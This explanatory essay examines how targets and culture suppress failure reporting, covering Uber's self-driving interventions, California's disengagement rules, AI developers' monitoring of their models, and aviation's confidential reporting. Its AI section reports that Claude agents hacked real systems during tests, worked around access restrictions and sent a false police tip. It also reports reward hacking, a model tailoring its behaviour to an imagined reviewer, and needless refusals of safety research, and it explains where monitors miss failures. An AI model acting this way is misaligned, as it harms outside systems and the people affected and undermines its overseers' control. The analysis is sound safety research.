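Edmondson's comparison with blameless drug reactions suggests another check. Nobody thinks a clerk was careless when an AI agent crashes, but a clerk who reports a swapped digit may have to explain how it almost reached a customer. If a new adoption target takes up clerks' time, reports of both should fall. If it makes clerks afraid of looking careless, reports of swapped digits should fall much further than reports of crashes.

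## Self-driving tests in which human interventions became a score

A hospital that counts overrides against its scanning target gives nurses a reason to avoid overrides. Similarly, a company testing self-driving cars can discourage human interventions by measuring progress in miles between them, even though its engineers learn from those interventions where the software failed.

### What a takeover tells the engineers

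In a self-driving test car, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes control if something goes wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how this worked at Uber's self-driving division in early 2018. The driver could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing a red knob. A tablet then showed two icons for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a harmless one, usually odd behaviour by the software. The driver tapped one if possible, and later reported the takeover to a supervisor.

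The car also recorded what its sensors detected, how the software classified each object and what the software planned to do. An engineer could go to the moment of the takeover and find, for example, that the software had mistaken a cyclist for a car. A clerk who corrects an invoice without telling anyone leaves engineers far less evidence. But somebody still has to show engineers where in the recordings to look. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reports that Uber's cars were covering more than 20,000 miles a week by March 2017.

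Uber turned these events into three measures: miles per intervention, miles per "critical" intervention that avoided possible harm, and miles per "bad experience", such as harsh braking.

### How the score can rise without better software

Better software and easier roads both raise the number of miles per intervention. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports that in one week of March 2017, Uber's cars needed a takeover about every 0.67 miles on Scottsdale Road in Arizona and every 1.3 miles on a loop by the state university. At those rates, 1,000 miles split evenly between the two routes would give a score of 0.88 miles per intervention. Driving 800 of those miles on the loop would raise the score to 1.09, a 24 per cent improvement with the same software.

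Drivers can also raise the score by intervening less. Suppose a driver takes over 100 times in 1,300 miles, or once every 13 miles, and 30 of those takeovers are precautions. If the driver lets the software keep driving in those 30 cases, the score rises to almost 19 miles per takeover. The engineers lose 30 examples of doubtful driving, and one of those cases might end in a collision.

This penalty is more direct than the one in an office with a usage target. A clerk can report every swapped digit and still reach 200 queries, whereas every takeover lowers miles per intervention. But safety drivers have a strong reason to intervene because they are in the car. Pressure to raise the score should therefore mostly affect cases where the driver expects no harm from waiting, much as workers under pressure mainly leave minor injuries unreported.

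An inattentive driver also raises the score. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it rarely fails, an effect called automation complacency. These invented figures show how that could affect the score over 1,000 miles.

| | Early software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that need a takeover | 100 | 50 |
| Share the driver catches | 90% | 60% |
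| Takeovers | 90 | 30 |
| Miles per intervention | 11 | 33 |
| Mistakes nobody catches | 10 | 20 |

The software makes half as many mistakes and the score triples, but twice as many mistakes go uncaught.

### Uber's 13-mile target and the chief executive's ride

Morris (2017) reports that Uber's drivers took over once every 0.8 miles in the week ending 8 March 2017, counting takeovers of every kind. A year later, the company was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Autofile (2018) reports that The New York Times learned this from company documents and two people familiar with the operation. Boing Boing (2018) gives 13 miles as the actual average, but Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* also describes it as a target Uber had not reached.

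Journalists compared this with about 5,600 miles for Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. The comparison probably exaggerates Waymo's lead, because Waymo's figure came from tests in California, where companies could leave routine takeovers out of their public counts. The journalists didn't explain which takeovers counted towards Uber's target.

Uber also wanted to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving programme, and 12News reported that he was due to visit Arizona in April. People familiar with the operation told the New York Times that the local team hoped to take him on a ride without human intervention. There is no sign of a formal target for smooth rides, but a safety driver on such a ride would know that intervening, even as a sensible precaution, could spoil it.

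None of these reports shows that managers told drivers to intervene less, or that any driver held back from intervening. Some evidence also suggests that Uber did not apply the score to individuals. The driver in the fatal crash had earned a reward for her performance in late 2017, and Uber told the NTSB that the criteria for it were professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

### The crash in Tempe

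On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

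The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and give the driver time to take over. The software did not alert the driver when that second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible.

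The design therefore relied on the driver to override the car, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car had gone 19 minutes without a takeover, which would have looked like good driving if judged only by miles per intervention.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by failing to assess risks adequately, oversee drivers effectively, or take measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations was also doing that job. The other contributing factors were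 the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

These findings mention neither the 13-mile target nor the chief executive's ride, and the press reports don't show that either contributed to the crash. The driver did not see the danger and then hold back to protect a score. The case supports the claim that overrides fail when people stop watching more than the claim that targets make people reluctant to intervene.

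According to a footnote in the report, Uber expected drivers to intervene in emergencies only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. A driver who followed this rule closely would let some misclassifications pass, and engineers would get fewer examples of the kind of error that occurred in Tempe. But the tablet's "Autonomy" icon suggests that Uber also wanted to hear about harmless takeovers, so drivers may have had conflicting guidance about when to intervene.

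Each car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have checked whether drivers were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Most checks followed a report of a possible violation, and no colleague had reported this driver.

She was also alone in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put a second person in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. It then had the driver do the recording too, saying that the tablet had made this simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reports that some people had safety concerns about the change. The NTSB concluded that it removed a layer of protection and added to the driver's work. It also left the driver as the only person in the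 car who could notice a software failure.

Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Yet the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It is unclear whether the engineers did not receive drivers' reports of these encounters or received them and did not act.

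When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Companies could measure progress with similar simulations, running new software on recordings of old takeovers and counting the remaining mistakes. Drivers could then intervene whenever they had doubts, and each takeover would add a test case without lowering a score.

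### The warning five days before

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about the safety of Uber's self-driving programme. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reports that he also complained of near misses that nobody had properly investigated. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. The Information, a technology news site, published the email in December after checking its claims with current and former employees, according to Fortune (2018).

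Miller's description implies about 14 cases of damage in February alone. The records Uber gave the NTSB listed 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Those records covered only cars driving themselves, whereas Miller may also have counted damage that happened while people were driving. If so, both could be right, but an executive who saw only the official figures would have seen much less reason for concern.

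The email shows that at least one manager spoke up while the company was under pressure to make progress. Uber had little time to act on it before the crash. But the complaint about near misses points to an older problem, because drivers' reports can't improve the software if nobody investigates them.

### California's public score

California made a similar count public. From 2014, companies testing on its roads had to report each year how many miles their cars drove themselves and how often they "disengaged". A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies therefore had to judge which precautionary takeovers had been necessary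 for safety.

That judgement could greatly change the result. Google reported 124 disengagements in its 2016 figures, about one every 5,000 miles, but noted that its cars also switched in and out of autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Counting even 2,000 of those would have cut the average to about 300 miles per disengagement.

The reports left out simulations, private roads, tests in other states and commercial services. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". People still used them to compare companies, including Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group opposed to Uber's attempt to limit its legal liability, whose *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner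 Nuro Could Not Go* used the reports for the year to November 2025.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox appears three times as reliable as Waymo. That gap is too large to be chance, but it could reflect different routes or different judgements about what to count. Waymo also carries paying passengers in California, and those trips don't count as test miles, so more of its testing may involve new places and unfinished software.

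Nuro's figure had been 2,044 miles a year earlier. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. Consumer Watchdog treated the fall as evidence that the cars weren't ready. If Nuro's drivers were being more careful, the company got bad publicity for something regulators should want. Such rankings gave every company a reason to discourage takeovers, though there is no evidence that any did.

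### What California requires now

California has now dropped the count of human interventions. The change first appeared in a revised draft in December 2025, and the state's DMV adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the companies' argument that drivers often disengage the software for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, had welcomed the change in its comments on the draft.

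After a 120-day phase-in period, companies testing with a driver must file monthly reports of takeovers made in response to a "system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking, crashes and miles driven. Companies testing without a driver must report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. Stranded cars are hard to hide because other road users see them, and the department had previously learned of them from social media and the news.

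Safety drivers can now take over as a precaution without worsening a public score. But companies could start trying to keep the number of hard-braking events low, even though a car sometimes should brake hard. To allow for this, the department raised the threshold so that fewer harmless or appropriate stops would count. A stop now counts only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

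The new definition may also leave out some informative overrides. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, even though it never recognised the pedestrian. If an attentive driver had braked in time in a similar case on a California road, the company would have had to report the takeover under the old rules because safety required it, but under the new ones only if it judged that the misclassification was a system failure.

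## AI companies that rely on their own staff to notice misbehaving models

At an AI company, the first people to see a new model misbehave are often employees who are using it for other work rather than monitoring it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on these employees to report misbehavior. It describes how in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, which explain how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

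Part of each report covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research. That part doesn't cover accidental errors such as a swapped digit. But the company would learn of sabotage through many of the same channels as it would learn of a wrong invoice, and some of those channels depend on people volunteering what they know.

### Thumbs-down buttons and internal chat

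Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The company based this rating mainly on tests of its models' capabilities and behaviour, but it also listed safeguards that might reveal a problem in use. One is informal monitoring by employees, who report odd behaviour with the thumbs-down button or in internal chat channels. A new model usually goes through days or weeks of internal use before it becomes the default, and employees are most inclined to report problems in the first few days.

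Relying on staff to notice misbehaving models is sensible, because the company gets the most reports while few people depend on the model. But a drop in reports in later weeks doesn't show that the model is behaving better, since employees may have got used to its faults. A fault that appears only in rare tasks may also turn up after most people have stopped looking.

Anthropic also expects outside users to report "significantly strange behaviors" through thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media. The report gives no figure for how often employees or customers flag problems. At Google, developers rated only 0.6 per cent of a coding assistant's turns.

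Anthropic's employees missed at least one odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the model sometimes refused to help with certain AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not identify the refusals itself, but points out that it learned of them before releasing the model. It also considers them rare in ordinary use, which may be why employees hadn't noticed them.

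### Automatic review of coding sessions

Much of Anthropic's internal work goes through Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands. It usually asks the employee before running a command they haven't approved in advance. Anthropic considers this check weak because nearly all the commands are harmless, so people stop reading them carefully. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking. They may skim the code later but are less likely to notice a bad change as it happens.

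Anthropic has a second model review some of its employees' sessions. In February, this model covered more than 90 per cent of employees and checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands in their sessions. It also read the earlier actions in the session, so it saw more than a tenth of the work. If it picked a tenth of actions at random, it would check at least one action in about 88 per cent of sessions with 20 actions.

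The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, and software summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 of the transcripts each week.

In an early test, the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated sabotage attempts, and all but one of 88 other test cases. These are good results, but Anthropic did not test the filter that removes false alarms. If the filter wrongly discarded one genuine case in ten, the 91 per cent would fall to about 82. The test cases involved deliberate sabotage, so they didn't measure how often the supervisor would notice an agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

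People also review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, and a model checks whether each change matches its description. These reviews cover most of the important code for building and running models, but less of the research code.

### What happens after a report

When employees discover odd behaviour, Anthropic is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to it if the problem is major. For example, it set up a task force on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task properly. It is less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe.

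A company can't investigate every small oddity its employees report. But employees whose reports lead nowhere may stop making them, including reports that would have mattered when combined with similar ones from colleagues.

Anthropic did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour but thinks they might miss subtler cases that lack clear proof. The company had a measured catch rate for the automatic supervisor on test cases, but none for the whole process from an employee's message to a fix.

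### When the absence of incidents becomes evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that some of the company's conclusions about the reliability of its monitoring might be overconfident.

In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. How strongly that supports the conclusion depends on how likely users were to notice and report a failure.

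The inference is fairly sound for major incidents, because anyone seriously harmed by a model would probably complain. It is much weaker for a small flaw slipped into a program, which might have no visible effect for months. METR had noticed some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's tests of the model had missed, and suspected there were others.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's view that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development fast enough to be dangerous.

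Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and described how they monitored their own use of AI. METR considered whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

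METR is unusually open about the limits of this exercise. Any company could withdraw without the public learning of it, and could remove non-public information about itself. Because METR needs good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to its conclusions. An evaluator can therefore have a milder version of the clerk's problem, since a report may damage the goodwill its next review depends on. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

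### Intrusions that nobody noticed for months

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. The hack took OpenAI's officials by surprise, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

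In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth intrusion, which had happened that January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million with such signs. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 working years to read those 9.2 million.

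The thumbs-down button didn't help in these cases because Claude worked without any human turns, for between 10 and 34 active hours per run. Informal monitoring depends on an employee watching the model work, so people see less of what agents do as agents do more work alone.

Part of Anthropic's argument is that its monitoring would pick up serious misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, questions this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because the company overlooked the intrusions until events at OpenAI led it to look back. His objection is fair for test runs, which Anthropic monitored much less than everyday coding, but weaker for coding sessions, where the supervisor was already checking some of the actions.

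Other problems also lasted for months. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company considered the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations involved. Fortune reported that in July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. People who take a model's message for spam are unlikely to complain to the company that made the model.

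A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters, which are meant to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A contractor asking ordinary questions would have seen no difference.

These cases show that a major AI developer can go months without learning of a serious failure, even with a large safety staff and a full set of logs. They don't suggest that pressure to use AI kept anyone from reporting a problem. In the four intrusions, no user was present to feel such pressure.

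### What Anthropic changed

In an April update, Anthropic still called the overall risk very low, but said it was higher than for earlier models and that the company would have to speed up its work on safeguards. It let technical employees read passages it had removed from the public version, which gives people who know the systems a chance to object if the company overstates how well it monitors them.

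Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers events up to mid-July and raises its rating of misalignment risk to "low". By then, the company had added safeguards that block actions as well as ones that review them afterwards. Its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters. The report also discloses a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, so Anthropic could not fully check what had happened.

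On 31 August, Anthropic announced further changes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A new program now monitors for and blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by agents.

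The same announcement describes a failure that more monitoring would not have fixed. Automatic checks flagged faulty training environments (the practice tasks a model learns from), but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic doesn't say that this pace caused the wrong dismissals, but reviewers with a growing queue would have had less time for each flag.

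In October, METR reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubt that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests, based on examples that appear only in the unpublished version of the report.

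This weakens one reading of the August rating. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, it could rise with the next model even if the monitoring gets no worse. The review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR has since gained much better access. Akinai (2026), on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish. The six can look for failures without worrying about an Anthropic manager's opinion of them, though METR still depends on companies agreeing to let it in.

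METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI would have had few ways other than its employees to learn of a failure in the remaining 6 to 25 per cent.

### Whether AI developers press their own staff

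Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. But people can use a tool heavily without a quota because it helps them. There is no evidence here that Anthropic or OpenAI sets its staff a usage quota, so the claim that targets discourage reporting can't be applied directly to either company.

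Meta is closer to the cases described earlier. It develops its own models, and around the time of METR's four-company exercise, some of its engineering groups had goals for AI-written code and an employee's leaderboard ranked the heaviest AI users. Comparing how often staff reported odd model behaviour at Meta and at a company without such goals would help show whether the goals discourage reporting. METR's public report doesn't include this comparison because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

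Even without a quota, engineers at these companies may find it hard to stop using AI. An engineer who loses trust in an agent and goes back to writing code by hand will probably fall behind colleagues who keep using it. If so, usage may not drop much when a model fails, as is also the case under a target, and the company has to rely more on what staff tell it.

Commercial pressure could affect reports too, since a serious fault might delay a release. Anthropic's recent conduct is some evidence that the company still acts on bad news. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing that the model had learned to tailor its behavior to an imagined reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for repair. Employees who see their company accept delays like these have reason to think that reporting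 a problem will lead to action. However, these examples come from Anthropic's own account, which is less likely to include any warnings it ignored.

Reporting a model's strange behavior is also a more normal part of the job at an AI developer than at a wholesaler, where a billing clerk who finds a swapped digit has only found a nuisance. A researcher who finds that Claude has deceived someone may have found something worth studying. Reporting a fault therefore probably harms a person's standing less than it would in most offices, at least when colleagues find the fault interesting.

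### What logs can catch

A developer may not need staff to volunteer reports if software can read every transcript. This argument is strong for failures that leave a recognisable trace, such as an agent contacting an outside address during a sealed test. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors, they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the intrusions, and employees could not have read 9.2 million transcripts themselves.

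But monitoring also requires knowing what should have happened. One of Anthropic's newer after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, the most worrying of the four, because it accepted the model's mistaken view that the environment was simulated. Someone who knew the connection was live would not have made that error. None of the four sets of instructions specified which systems Claude was allowed to access, so the transcripts contained no clear rule to check its actions against.

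Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write down the permitted targets and actions and give this information to the monitor, so that software can use some of what people know in its checks. The company also expects to work more closely with the people who build training environments so that its automatic flags become more accurate.

This is harder for everyday requests, because people seldom write down everything they want. In a June 2026 summary, METR (2026) rates incidents partly by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, and often only the user can say what that scope was. Suppose the wholesaler's customer phones to cut an order from 40 boxes to 30, and the agent bills for 40. The invoice matches the written order, so a program comparing the two finds no error, but the clerk who took the call knows the bill should be for 30.

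These invented figures show how much a fall in staff reports would matter for each kind of failure if the monitor and the staff found failures independently.

| | Agent leaves a sealed test | Agent misreads what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the monitor | 90 | 10 |
| Share of the rest that staff report | 10% | 20% |
| Failures missed by both | 9 | 72 |
| Missed by both if staff report half as often | 9.5 | 81 |

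Halving the reporting rate adds 0.5 missed failures in the first column and 9 in the second. A developer worried mainly about agents leaving their test environments could therefore lose most of its volunteers without missing many more failures. A company that uses agents for billing would miss many more, because most of its failures are likely to be misunderstandings.

A company can also use staff reports to estimate how many failures its monitor misses. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population, in which they catch and mark some animals, then check how many of a second catch already have marks. Suppose the monitor finds 200 genuine failures in a month and staff report 50, including 30 that the monitor also found. The monitor has found 60 per cent of the failures that staff reported. If it also found 60 per cent of the failures that staff didn't report,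 there were about 333 failures in total, and both the monitor and staff missed about 113 of them.

The true number would probably be higher, since subtle errors are hard for both people and software to spot. But the estimate requires staff reports as well as the monitor's list. If pressure to use AI cut the staff reports from 50 to five, with three of them also on the monitor's list, the calculation would still give 333, but one more or one fewer match would change it to 250 or 500. The monitor would find as many failures as before, but the company would have little idea how many it was missing.

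## Confidential reporting in aviation and the reporting rules for AI

A company that relies on staff to notice AI failures needs them to report those failures even when doing so could harm them. Pilots face a similar risk when they make a mistake, because the regulator that wants to hear about it can also fine them or suspend their licences. Since 1976 the United States has collected their reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which protects those who file them. The new laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report serious harm, and they do much less for an employee who sees an office AI agent fail.

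### A near miss that only one airline learned from

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it through United's new internal programme, and the airline warned its other pilots.

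NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says airlines then had no way to share such a warning with each other. AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that the wording of clearances confused its crews. According to the article, the FAA didn't know what to do with the information. Either way, the warning did not reach TWA's crew. Similarly, if a wholesaler tells only its own clerks that an AI agent has swapped digits, the provider's other customers don't get the warning.

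The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The main pilots' union said that the FAA could not be the one to receive reports, since it also punished pilots. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space agency, to run the system. NASA researches aviation but doesn't enforce its rules. The FAA still pays for most of the system. NASA doesn't let the people who analyse reports hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

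NASA began collecting reports in April 1976 and soon received about 400 a month, up from none. The new recipient may not explain the whole increase. The FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, and a committee of unions and industry groups promoted the system to their members. An employer that copied only the independent recipient might see a smaller increase.

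### How NASA removes the name

A pilot describes the event on a form with a detachable strip for contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the pilot to clarify something, which an anonymous form wouldn't allow. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also removes other identifying details, so the airport often appears as "ZZZ" in the public database, and destroys the original report.

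Researchers and other pilots can read what happened and why without learning who was involved. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Reports of accidents or crimes are not confidential, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

### What a pilot gains by reporting

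The FAA promises not to seek these reports from NASA or use them to punish anyone. It may still learn of a mistake in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. In that case it can record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
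- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

The waiver adds something that was missing from the billing clerk's decision. The clerk reports a fault if p · b > c + t, that is, if the expected value of a fix exceeds the effort of reporting plus the harm to the clerk's standing. For a pilot, the rule is closer to

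p · b + w > c + t

where w is the expected value of the waiver. The pilot gets this benefit even if nobody fixes the hazard, while NASA's removal of names keeps t low. In the earlier example of a clerk under a usage target, the expected gain from a report was 18 minutes and the total cost was 26. A personal benefit worth slightly more than 8 minutes would have been enough for the clerk to report.

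An employer could offer a similar waiver. A clerk who approved a wrong invoice by mistake and reported it within a week would not lose marks for it in a performance review. The waiver would be useful to the clerk because the office's records show who approved each invoice.

People also report for reasons other than immunity. According to AOPA, about 42 per cent of ASRS reports do not involve a broken rule. For the rest, there is no way to tell how many pilots would have filed without the waiver.

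The FAA's promise also doesn't bind airlines, so a pilot who fears their employer has to rely on NASA to keep their name secret. Confidentiality is harder to protect in a small office. If only two clerks handle a customer's account, an unsigned report about that customer's invoice probably came from one of them.

### What the reports have changed

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million reports, with more than 10,000 now arriving in most months. Some are copies that airlines forward from their own reporting schemes, so the growth since 1976 does not simply show that people have become more willing to report.

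When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to an organisation able to fix it. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA promised to correct a chart that differed from the one its controllers used. Pilots also reported blinding light from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert, and the mirrors now point in a different direction.

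Some changes affected the whole industry. NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight, such as take-off and landing.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The evidence that the system works therefore comes from individual fixes, not a measured fall in crashes.

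### Why the reports can't show how often something happens

NASA doesn't check most reports for accuracy, and pilots decide whether to file one. The FAA warns that the data generally shouldn't be used to study trends, because people differ in how motivated they are to report and in whether they have heard of the system. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concludes that voluntary reports cannot provide statistically valid measures of safety.

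NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the 39 per cent fall does not show that flying became safer. A smaller fall in an ordinary year is easy to misread. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting scheme for charter operators, received 2,079 reports in 2025, fewer than the year before. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats the decline as an encouraging sign of better safety, but the foundation also plans to check whether "Reporting Fatigue" is the cause. A manager who hears fewer complaints about an AI agent should likewise consider whether people are reporting fewer of its failures.

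Since the 1990s, several airlines have also analysed data from flight recorders, which doesn't depend on pilots' willingness to report and can cover every flight of a suitably equipped aircraft. The recorders show what the aircraft did but not what the pilot intended, which an ASRS analyst can find out by phoning the pilot.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets monitoring duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI used for certain purposes in eight listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Three of the Act's articles deal with failures after release.

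Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, about how their systems perform throughout their working lives. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority.

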